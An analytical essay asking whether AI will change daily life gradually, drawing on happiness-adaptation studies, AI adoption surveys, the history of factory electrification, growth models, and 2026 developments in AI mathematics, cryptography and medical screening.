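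In 1971, the psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell proposed the "hedonic treadmill", the idea that events change people's happiness only temporarily. *Reactions to macro-level shocks and re-examination of adaptation theory using Big Data* reports that some later researchers concluded that adaptation was quick, complete and inevitable. Much of the early evidence compared different people at a single time, such as people with and without spinal injuries. These comparisons can't rule out that the injured people had been unusually happy before their injuries.

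In *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (2008), Clark, Diener and colleagues avoided this problem by following the same West Germans from 1984 to 2003. Every year, the participants rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. On average, they adapted fully to marriage, divorce, the death of a spouse, the birth of a child and being laid off. The death of a spouse caused the sharpest drop, but most of it was gone after two years.

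Unemployment was the exception. In the first year it lowered men's satisfaction by 0.76 points compared with being outside the labor force, and after five or more years it still lowered it by 0.52. Women's satisfaction fell by 0.53 points in the first year. The estimates for later years were smaller but imprecise, because few women in the sample stayed unemployed that long. Men who would become unemployed within a year were already 0.27 points less satisfied.

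In this study, the effect of being laid off faded, but the effect of staying out of work mostly persisted. This suggests that people who lose their jobs to AI could recover well if they soon found other work. Altman's forecast would then depend on new jobs appearing as well as on human resilience.

*Unemployment alters the set point for life satisfaction* (2004), which followed more than 24,000 people in Germany over 15 years, found that people who lost their jobs did not, on average, fully regain their former satisfaction even after they found work again. Earlier unemployment also did not reduce the effect of a new spell. *Does it Really Feel the Same?* (Luhmann and Eid, 2009) found that satisfaction generally fell further with repeated unemployment. This is the opposite of habituation, and it would be bad news for workers who repeatedly retrain for new occupations, only for AI to become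 able to do those too.

East Germany after reunification in 1990 may be the closest of these cases to an economy-wide shock. *The long-lasting impact of unemployment on life satisfaction* reports on 355 people the same age, half of whom had been unemployed at some point by 1996, when they were 23. In 2016 only 2 percent were out of work, but those who had ever been unemployed were still less satisfied with their lives than those who hadn't. Some of them may have been less satisfied before they were unemployed, so unemployment may not explain the whole difference.

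People seem to get used to gains more reliably than to losses. *Repeated Bereavement Takes Its Toll on Subjective Well-Being* cites a meta-analysis in which well-being stayed lower after unemployment, divorce and the death of a spouse, while the boost from marriage and childbirth did not last. This conflicts with the German results on divorce and widowhood but matches them on unemployment. If the same pattern holds for AI, people may soon take better medical advice for granted but continue to mind losing their work.

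### When abilities outrun expectations

Expectations also take time to adjust, and AI could improve faster than they adjust. Suppose people expect AI to be as capable as it was a fixed number of years ago. If capability grows exponentially, the ratio of actual to expected capability stays constant. If capability doubles every year and expectations lag by one year, AI is always twice as capable as people expect. They could plausibly get used to that, which would support Altman's forecast. But if capability doubles every three months, AI is always 16 times as capable as they expect. With a four-year lag, as in the weather example, the ratio would be 16 even if capability doubled only once a year.

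The lag for AI may well be shorter than for weather, since the news covers each new model. People can also anticipate a trend, and anyone who expected capability to double every year would not be surprised when it did. But Kurzweil observed that people mistake a short piece of an exponential for a straight line, so most would probably still expect too little.

Hyperbolic growth would be harder to get used to, because the ratio of actual to expected capability rises over time. If the curve reaches infinity at date T, the ratio is (T − t + L) / (T − t). With a lag L of one year, AI is 12.5 percent more capable than people expect when eight years remain, twice as capable when one year remains, and five times as capable when three months remain. People who had taken every earlier step calmly would then face larger surprises each month, with less time to absorb them.

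## Why AI spreads slowly into work and daily life

AI can surprise people only once it reaches them, and a new ability from a laboratory takes several slow steps to change anyone's working day. Altman's forecast has come to rely on this slowness, which he calls the economy's inertia.

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the fullest case that these steps determine how quickly AI spreads. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy, as electricity and the internet did, but over decades. In a follow-up that September, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they explained that the effects would arrive gradually even if models kept improving rapidly, because benefits and harms come from using AI, which takes longer than developing it. They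 also asked readers not to treat a disappointing new model as support for their view.

### Four steps and what slows them

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process into four steps. Researchers invent methods that give AI a new ability, companies build products on it, and people start using the products. Finally, organizations change how they work, and sometimes the rules around the work, to get the full benefit. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate this with programming. Large language models came first, then code editors built on them, and then people used the editors to make simple apps. His example of the last step is "extreme personalization", which presumably means software made to suit one person. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, adds that researchers learn from real-world use, so slow adoption can also slow further invention.

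Turning an ability into a product takes longest where mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned to beat any human at chess within hours because it could play against itself and losing did no harm. Self-driving cars also improve by driving and learning from the results, but this took more than two decades because safety limited how far developers could expand each round of testing. Narayanan and Kapoor make this comparison, which AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) quotes and disputes. They also describe a tool for predicting sepsis made by Epic, a hospital software company. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

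Even when a product works, people must be allowed to use it and must want to. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and the EU's AI Act puts strict requirements on high-risk systems. A doctor who follows a chatbot's bad advice can face a malpractice suit. Where no law applies, habit can slow adoption just as much. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's guide, ChatGPT had offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, for almost a year, yet fewer than 1 percent of users tried one on any given day. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Since a small design change removed much of that obstacle, not every obstacle of this kind will last for decades.

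Reorganizing is usually the slowest step because many people have to agree to it. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernizing are plain. Even a willing organization may gain little if AI speeds up only a small part of the process. Suppose an insurer takes 20 days to settle a claim, with four days spent reading and writing and 16 spent waiting for documents, inspections and approvals. If AI did all the reading and writing instantly, the customer would still wait 16 days.

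Narayanan and Kapoor say they repeatedly find that earlier software has already sped up many of the tasks AI handles well, and that the remaining delays come from regulation and other outside constraints. They also say that in legal services, competition can cancel out the gains. If the lawyers on both sides of a case can write twice as many motions, neither client is better off and the judge has more to read.

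### From describing bottlenecks to widening them

By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) had announced a research organization, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They still hold that human and organizational change will limit the pace of transformation more than AI's capabilities will, but they now criticize two groups. In their view, many AI chief executives take AI's potential seriously but ignore the bottlenecks, while other people understand the bottlenecks well but treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want the technology to fit around them.

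Kapoor and colleagues think analysis should start with the bottlenecks. If clinical trials will hold up new medicines however fast AI discovers them, for example, they ask whether the trials could be faster. They see resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers as a harm of defending the status quo, though they agree that slowing change can give people time to shape it. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor barely discussed recursive self-improvement, because they thought no improvement in an AI's design could remove obstacles outside the AI, but measuring progress toward it is now the first item on the new lab's research agenda.

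This revision makes inertia a less reliable basis for Altman's forecast. If AI spreads slowly partly because of rules and institutions that people can reform, its spread could speed up. Some of the researchers who have described these obstacles most carefully are now looking for ways to reduce them.

### Forty years of electric motors

The standard historical example of slow adoption is the electrification of American factories. The economist Paul David used it in a 1990 article, "The Dynamo and the Computer", to explain why computers had so far done little for productivity. "The Dynamo, the Computer and ChatGPT", a newsletter post written just after his death, applies his explanation to AI.

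Thomas Edison built generating stations in Manhattan and London in 1881, and about two years later the first electric motors were driving factory machinery. In 1900, motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) puts electricity's share at just over 50 percent in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929.

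Much of the delay came from old equipment that still worked. Steam-powered factories ran their machines from heavy rotating shafts and belts. Replacing a serviceable plant did not pay, so owners added electric motors to what they had. In this system, called group drive, one motor turned a section of shafting that drove several related machines. The larger gains came from unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. Without overhead shafts to support, factories no longer needed such strong walls. Owners could build on a single story, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and alter one department without shutting down the rest.

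Productivity grew faster after the reorganization. For about three decades, manufacturing output per unit of labor and capital had grown by less than 1 percent a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5 percent a year, and productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries.

David and Wright warn against crediting the motor alone. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. Plentiful investment in the 1920s also helped firms build new plants. The supply of cheap power itself had a political cause, because utilities had largely escaped regulation by town governments and could build regional networks.

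A company that gives its staff a chatbot and leaves their jobs otherwise unchanged is probably at the group-drive stage. If so, the history supports Altman's expectation of a quiet period but gives less reason to expect that it will last. Factories changed slowly for a generation and then quickly for a decade, so a forecast for the 1920s based on the slow pace of the 1890s would have been badly wrong.

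### How much American business uses AI

The US Census Bureau runs the largest regular survey of AI use by businesses. Every two weeks, the bureau sends it to 200,000 businesses from a pool of 1.2 million, so each business answers about once every twelve weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The survey asks whether the business has used AI in the last two weeks.

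Estimates of how many businesses use AI depend heavily on how the survey question is worded. When the Census Bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services, 3.7 percent of businesses said yes in September 2023 and about 10 percent in late 2025, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). In November 2025 the Bureau broadened the question to cover any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18 percent without any sudden change in the businesses. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* tracks the newer series, which rose from 17.3 percent that November to 24.6 percent in the two weeks ending October 4, 2026. Willison calculates that about 41 percent of firms with 250 or more employees use AI, compared with 21 to 24 percent of those with fewer than 50.

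On October 19, 2026, because of an executive order, the Bureau began asking businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. Taken literally, the new wording would mean that about a quarter of American businesses already use superintelligence, so later figures will need careful interpretation.

The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) gives a much higher figure, with more than half of businesses paying for an AI product or service by September 2026. Unused subscriptions could hardly explain a gap this large, so the two figures probably cover different sets of businesses.

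*How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of workers rather than firms. In the third quarter of 2026, 53 percent of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it daily. The first figure is higher than the Census figure partly because Gallup counts people who use AI only a few times a year, while the Census asks about the last two weeks. Employees can also use a chatbot at work even if their employer hasn't adopted AI.

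### Using AI and being changed by it

A business could truthfully answer yes to the Census question because one employee had asked a chatbot to polish one email, so a yes shows only that someone there has used AI. Researchers have to ask about results, such as hours, output or profit, to find out whether AI has changed a business, and those answers are much less dramatic.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Sixty-nine percent of their firms used AI, but nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. This means at least roughly six in seven of the firms using AI saw no effect. More than two thirds of the executives used AI regularly themselves, for an average of an hour and a half a week. They expected it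 to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, which is less than American factories gained in four months of the 1920s.

*The state of AI in 2026*, published in August by the consulting firm McKinsey, found that 37 percent of companies surveyed reported any effect of AI on operating profit, a share that had not grown. The companies judged the effect themselves, and a company can't easily tell how much of its profit comes from AI. Still, AI use was rising during this period, so one would expect the share to have grown if profits followed quickly.

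The Census Bureau has also asked businesses how AI affected their total employment. According to Tabarrok, 94.6 percent reported no change in the winter of 2023–24, and 95.7 percent reported none two years later. Most of the businesses did not use AI, so the survey results are weak evidence of how much it affected employment at those that did. In the first round, about as many businesses reported an effect on employment as reported using AI, which suggests that some answers were noise.

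Work has changed a great deal for a minority of people. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026. Among those with jobs, 55 percent used AI for work less than once a month, but 9 percent said it saved them eight or more hours a week, and they accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. Kemp found that frequent users spent less time searching for information and writing, while most noticed no change in how much they collaborated or in mental effort. Someone who saves a working day every week is experiencing a different transition from a colleague who has never used AI, so a national average may describe neither of them well.

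### Evidence that AI is spreading unusually fast

AI has spread quickly by the standards of earlier technologies. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that 40 percent of US adults were using generative AI in August 2024, within two years of its first mass-market product. Personal computers had reached only 20 percent after three years, and the internet had also spread more slowly. But most people used AI so seldom that it took up between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of work hours. In the passages that AI Futures Project quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor object that such comparisons ignore hours of use and the high price of early computers.

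The Census figures allow a rough comparison with electricity. When a technology follows the usual S-shaped (logistic) curve of adoption, the share p that has adopted it satisfies

p / (1 − p) = Ce^(kt)

where C and k are constants and t is time. The left side is the ratio of adopters to non-adopters, and it grows exponentially. For electric power in factories, the ratio went from about 1:19 in 1900 to 1:1 in 1919 and 4:1 in 1929, so it doubled roughly every four and a half to five years. For AI in businesses, it rose from 0.21 to 0.33 in under eleven months, which means it doubles about every 16 or 17 months. By this measure AI is spreading more than three times as fast, and if the trend continued, half of American businesses would use it by around the end of 2028.

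But this comparison overstates AI's spread relative to electricity's, because the electricity figures measure the share of factory power that came from electric motors, while the Census counts businesses that use AI. A factory with one electric motor and forty steam-driven machines would count as a full user by the Census method. The share of work hours spent using AI is a closer equivalent, and it was tiny in 2024.

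AI Futures Project replies that hours of use are a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. It also cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide cites an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 percent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent a year earlier. "Clinical decisions" covers more than diagnosis, but that doesn't seem enough to explain the gap, and neither number reliably shows how much medicine has changed.

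Narayanan and Kapoor also think AI adoption feels like a tsunami even though it is slow. The internet reached people gradually, as computers became cheaper and connections faster, and most people had some practice before they had to decide whether to buy. But a new AI ability can reach hundreds of millions of users overnight. Everyone who hears about it has to decide at once whether to use it, while being told that those who don't will fall behind. If they are right, slow diffusion may not produce the calm Altman expects.

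The most striking evidence of speed comes from software. *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, written by the programmer Jarred Sumner in July 2026, describes how AI agents moved Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to another programming language. The agents converted about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of new code. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, a November 2026 article in the newsletter Engineer's Codex, reports that one engineer, backed by a team, led most of that project. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

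These projects matter because companies keep old software for the same reason that factories kept steam-powered plants in David's account. It works, and replacing it costs too much. If agents make replacement cheap, one of the main causes of delay becomes much weaker. But rewriting software is a favorable case, since the old program shows what the new one should do and agents can check their work against it. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. Working out how a hospital should run once AI reads the scans is an open-ended task.

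### An AI that can do the adopting

All four steps look slow partly because people have to carry them out. An AI that could do a whole job might take over much of that work. It could operate a company's old software through the same screens the staff use, learn the routines by reading past correspondence, and draw up the plan for reorganizing the office. AI Futures Project argues that today's models already fit into existing work because they resemble people, so a lawyer can consult one much like a paralegal, whom a firm can hire without reorganizing its office.

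The group adds that the boldest users determine the pace of adoption, and that Narayanan and Kapoor focus too much on cautious ones such as hospitals. It cares most about adoption by AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies are skilled users and face little regulation. The group expects that if these companies reached superintelligence first, they could use it to overcome other obstacles, for instance by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape.

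Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the limits on AI come from outside the technology, and that they should. Making a model more capable does not change who is liable when a patient dies, grant the model a license, or repeal a statute. They concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

Their answer is strongest in medicine, aviation and the courts, where the law requires a responsible person, and much weaker in software or marketing. It also assumes that responsible people will take time to check the AI's work. A doctor who signs two hundred AI-written treatment plans a day without reading them is still liable for each one, but that liability no longer slows the use of AI. Lawyers have already filed documents citing cases that AI invented. Professional rules led to their embarrassment afterwards but did not stop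 them from using AI.

Comparing occupations would help decide between the two views. If AI's own shortcomings are the main obstacle, each better model should shorten the delay between AI gaining an ability and workplaces reorganizing around it, in hospitals as well as in software companies. If law and liability are the main obstacle, software companies should reorganize quickly while hospitals change little, however good the models become. The evidence so far fits the second pattern better, but it is rather old for such a fast-moving technology, because the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues were describing the three years before the 2026 rewrites.

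A second test is whether agents need to learn on the job. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan debate whether agents must fail at real tasks before they become reliable. Learning this way takes time and requires customers who will tolerate the mistakes. If an agent trained only in simulation worked well in an unfamiliar office from its first week, that would be strong evidence against such a speed limit.

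New firms could spread AI faster than established ones. Unit drive, in which each machine has its own electric motor, spread with new factories, and companies that build their work around AI from the start have no old systems to replace. If they quickly took customers from established firms, those firms' inertia would do little to slow the spread of AI. And if insurers began to cover medical or legal decisions that no person had reviewed, the frictions that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to last longest would have begun to weaken.

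## Whether superhuman science can leave daily life little changed

Altman expects AI to speed up science enormously while daily life stays much as before. One of the better reasons to think both could happen is that a new medicine has to go through many more steps than a new chatbot before people can use it. Before any doctor can prescribe it, researchers have to find the molecule and test it on cells, animals and people, a regulator has to approve it, and a company has to manufacture it.

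### From an idea to a pharmacy

Most discoveries reach ordinary people through roughly the same steps: an idea, experiments, trials, approval, manufacture and finally a purchase. Intelligence helps most at the start, because a better scientist has better ideas and needs fewer experiments to test them. It does much less to shorten the waiting, because cells divide at their own speed and patients have to take a drug for years before anyone knows whether it lengthens their lives.

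Computer scientists use a formula called Amdahl's law for programs that only partly benefit from extra processors, and it fits this path too. If a share f of the total time goes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole path speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

A hypothetical drug takes ten years to reach patients, three for research and seven for everything after it, so research is a fraction f = 0.3 of the total. If AI makes the research ten times faster, patients get the drug after 7.3 years, which is only 1.37 times faster overall. Even instant research would leave the other seven years, so better AI research alone could never make the whole process more than about 1.43 times faster.

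But the formula gives the wait for one drug, not the number of drugs. Suppose that from 2027 AI lets companies start trials of ten times as many good drugs each year, and that they can find enough patients and staff to run them. The usual number of new drugs would reach pharmacies each year until 2034, and ten times as many each year from then on. The slow steps would delay the effect on daily life but not reduce it.

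### Marginal returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, his 2024 essay on what AI could achieve if all goes well, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei applied the economic idea of marginal returns to intelligence. An air force that is short of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, so the marginal return to pilots is low. Amodei proposed asking, in the same way, how much being smarter helps with a particular task, and how soon.

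He listed five things that could limit a very intelligent AI: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. Particle physicists, for instance, have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them, and greater intelligence might not help them much.

Even so, Amodei guessed that AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. He reasoned that perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of progress in biology, and that these discoveries depend more on ingenuity than on long experiments. Biologists knew about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR for some 25 years before anyone realized how useful it could be for editing genes. Amodei thought AI could make such discoveries at least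 ten times as fast. He was very skeptical that it could deliver a century of progress in one year, because some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.

Amodei would object that the seven years in the drug example are not fixed. He argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so detecting the benefit takes huge studies. A common rule of thumb supports him. It says a trial needs about 16/d² patients in each group, where d is the size of the drug's effect in standard deviations. A trial of a weak drug (d = 0.2) therefore needs 400 patients per group, while a trial of a very strong one (d = 0.8) needs 25. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks approval should have taken only about two. If better research produced drugs so good that the later steps took one year instead of seven, instant research would cut the total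 from ten years to one.

The rule of thumb covers only benefits, though. Researchers need about 3,000 patients to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in a thousand, however well the drug works. If the side effect takes five years to appear, they also have to follow patients for that long. So Amodei's argument is strongest for treatments with large, quick effects and weakest for drugs that healthy people would take for decades.

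Altman is less sure how fast this kind of science can go. In a December 2026 podcast, which the Chinese news site Phoenix published in translation as *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026), he said he expected big advances in biology and medicine the following year. But he had no strong intuition about how much waiting for data from the physical world would slow scientific progress by AI, and experts had given him very different forecasts.

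### Weak links in the economy

Some economists reason similarly about the whole economy. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, argued that growth may depend less on what people do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". They built on William Baumol's "cost disease", in which goods from farms and factories get cheaper as productivity rises, and people spend a growing share of their money on services such as nursing, where productivity rises slowly. Eventually these services make up most of the economy, and their slow productivity growth limits overall growth.

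Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculated what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some of the economy's work and nothing else changed. If that work accounts for a share f of total costs, output grows by a factor of

(1 / (1 − f))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. When σ is below one, inputs substitute poorly and the scarcest ones act as weak links, so even unlimited software can't make up for a missing nurse. When σ is one half, the exponent is one, and the formula matches the one for a drug with instant research.

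Software makes up about 2 percent of American GDP, so with σ = 0.5, infinitely productive software would add only about 2 percent to output. Jones and Tonetti then consider infinitely productive AI that does half of all paid work, which is worth about a third of GDP. With σ = 0.3, the value they prefer, output rises by 19 percent, equal to roughly nine years of growth at the usual 2 percent.

The answer depends heavily on σ. If σ is one half, the same automation raises output by 50 percent, but if σ is three quarters, output more than triples. Past data can only suggest a value, because AI has not yet done most of the intellectual work in any economy.

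Their forecasts also vary with how fast machines improve. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, incomes in 2060 would be only 13 percent higher than on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth would approach 10 percent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor argues in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) that even the faster case is too slow, and expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 because he expects automation to come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine.

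I would be a mistake to read these models as forecasts of how life will feel, because GDP measures that badly.

As a product gets cheaper, it counts for less in GDP even while people use more of it. A cheap pill that prevented Alzheimer's disease would transform old age and might reduce measured spending on care. Coey (2025) argues more generally that large parts of an economy can change radically, and living standards can rise a lot, while overall growth stagnates. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of Jones's work, adds that better health could matter more to people than growth does.

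### Ordinary work before research

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that AI will change the economy mainly by doing ordinary jobs. They doubt that most people will experience its effects through science.

They first argue that formal research has contributed little to growth. American labor productivity grew by about 1.9 percent a year between 1988 and 2022. They attribute about 0.2 percentage points of that to private research and development and, more tentatively, a similar amount to public research. Together, these account for about a fifth of the growth. Employers also spend about 20 times as much on all labor as on research labor, so a company selling AI workers has a far bigger market outside the laboratory.

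They also think research is harder to automate than it looks. They judged that only six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do require only abstract reasoning, and that just one of those six is among the five most important. They expect AI to have taken over many jobs that are more routine than research by the time it can handle the other eight tasks, such as preparing tissue samples and directing studies.

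If Erdil and Barnett are right, people would see AI change their own work before it transformed science, the reverse of the order Altman expects. They agree with him that the transition will be gradual, and expect it to take years or even decades. But they call it "diffuse and salient", meaning it would reach most of the economy and most people would notice it, often because it had displaced workers.

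Their estimate of research's value leaves a lot out. For example, a vaccine that keeps a child alive does almost nothing for output per hour of work but matters enormously to the family. The events of 2026 also don't fit neatly into the sequence they predicted, since AI was proving famous theorems while most American employees still didn't use it daily. However, mathematics is nearly all abstract reasoning, which they expected to be the easiest part of research for AI, so biology will be a better test.

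### The mathematics of 2026

In November 2025, OpenAI expected AI to make only very small discoveries in 2026. Its models easily exceeded that forecast. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), in September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each.

On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* that the cause was a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven.

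On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians ran it through several checkers and confirmed it the next day. Forecasters had put the chance of anyone solving another Clay problem by the end of the year at 10 percent.

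Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The result concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers using formulas that differ only in some minus signs. Computers can find the determinant quickly, but the proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table.

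Few if any products, prices or public services seem to have changed because of these proofs. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the Riemann hypothesis was true, and programmers already find large primes by methods that don't depend on it. The proof of VP ≠ VNP rules out a computational shortcut that nobody had found. Engineers have long designed aircraft using approximate solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

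Discovery has become much faster, but human understanding is now the bottleneck, and even mathematicians can't use all of the new work yet. Terence Tao told an interviewer in March that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because a proof should require new mathematics. So far, nobody can tell whether Alpöge's proof does. His attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Romero (2026) in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

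Romero nonetheless thinks the proof changes everything. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, expected enormous consequences for mathematics and for people's understanding of what AI can do. Yates's narrower claim seems right. So far, the proof matters to most people as evidence about AI, and Williams points out that this evidence is ambiguous, since a model that solves the hardest problems in mathematics might still struggle to plan a wedding.

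A few weeks is also a short test. In 1940, the British mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had yet found a warlike purpose for number theory. In 1977, three researchers used it to invent RSA, an encryption method that later protected much of the internet.

### Weaknesses in internet cryptography

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). This cryptography relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, and the weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public, and the findings do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods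 designed to withstand quantum computers.

This mathematics had practical consequences within days of becoming public, and some came earlier. On December 2, the National Security Agency told operators of the most sensitive US government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI and Anthropic advance own cryptography deadlines after finding math weaknesses* (2026). That day eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the government's guidance in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. Bitcoin's price fell sharply, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048*.

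Most of these repairs have been decided on but not finished. The switch will take months even at two companies with strong reasons to hurry, and probably longer elsewhere. If it goes well, most people will notice only a few software updates. The episode shows that pure mathematics can matter almost immediately, but daily life could still feel unchanged.

The discovery spread quickly because an attack on encryption needs no patients, factory or license. Anyone who has the method can copy it and use it wherever the vulnerable encryption is running. Replacing the encryption takes much longer because engineers have to update every system that relies on it.

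Faster research helps attackers more than defenders. Suppose attackers need ten years of research to break a code and one month to exploit the result, while defenders need one year to design a replacement and five years to install it everywhere. If both start together, the defenders finish about four years before the attackers. If AI makes research ten times faster for both without speeding up the other steps, the attackers finish in thirteen months and the defenders in a little over five years, about four years too late. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, warns more generally that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because damage to one link can be enough to break a chain.

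Defenders were lucky in 2026 because they already had a replacement for the codes that AI might learn to break. In July, the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote that there could not be a better time for AI to get good at breaking codes, because the move to post-quantum methods was under way (quoted in Willison, 2026). He was responding to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which described attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Nobody had to replace a system because of these attacks, since they affected none in use.

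### AI in diagnosis and breast screening

Medical AI falls between a theorem and a new drug. It is software, so it needs no factory, but doctors still need evidence that it works on patients.

On October 22, 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, an AI system that makes diagnoses by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard simulated cases drawn from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80 percent and the physicians 47 percent, the company reported in *Building Medical Superintelligence*. But simulated patients don't forget symptoms or get worse while waiting for a scan, and a correct diagnosis helps less when no good treatment exists.

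Breast screening is further along. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of a Swedish randomized trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 percent less common in the AI group, though that difference could be due to chance. In interim results, AI had also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent.

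This trial began enrolling women in 2021, and its researchers had to follow them for two years to see which cancers the screening had missed. Better AI can't shorten that follow-up, because it depends on how fast tumors grow. When the full results appeared in January 2026, the AI tested was nearly five years old. Hospitals that insist on evidence this good will usually use systems far behind the best available, while those that don't will rely on tests like Microsoft's.

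### Which discoveries travel fast

The work that remains after a discovery is a better guide to how soon it will affect daily life than the field it comes from. Mathematics produced both a proof with no visible effect outside the subject and a weakness that governments acted on at once. If a computer can check a result and existing devices can run it, very little work remains. A better way to route delivery trucks could reach every driver in a software update. A new battery material still needs mines and factories, and testing a drug against aging requires waiting for trial participants to grow older.

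How fast a discovery spreads also depends on whether people can safely ignore it. Nobody had to do anything about the Riemann hypothesis. A hospital can put off buying a better diagnostic system for years, but a bank that puts off replacing broken encryption could lose its customers' money. Discoveries that threaten something already in use therefore tend to spread faster than those that only offer an improvement.

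This complicates Altman's forecast. Most of the cures, materials and new sources of energy that he expects to enrich the 2030s would take a long time to reach people, while newly discovered attacks can quickly disrupt daily life. People could live alongside superhuman science for years and notice it mainly when they are urgently told to replace things that used to be safe. Many of the benefits might then arrive close together, because they had entered trials and factories at about the same time.

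## How AI-driven AI research could end the gradual pace

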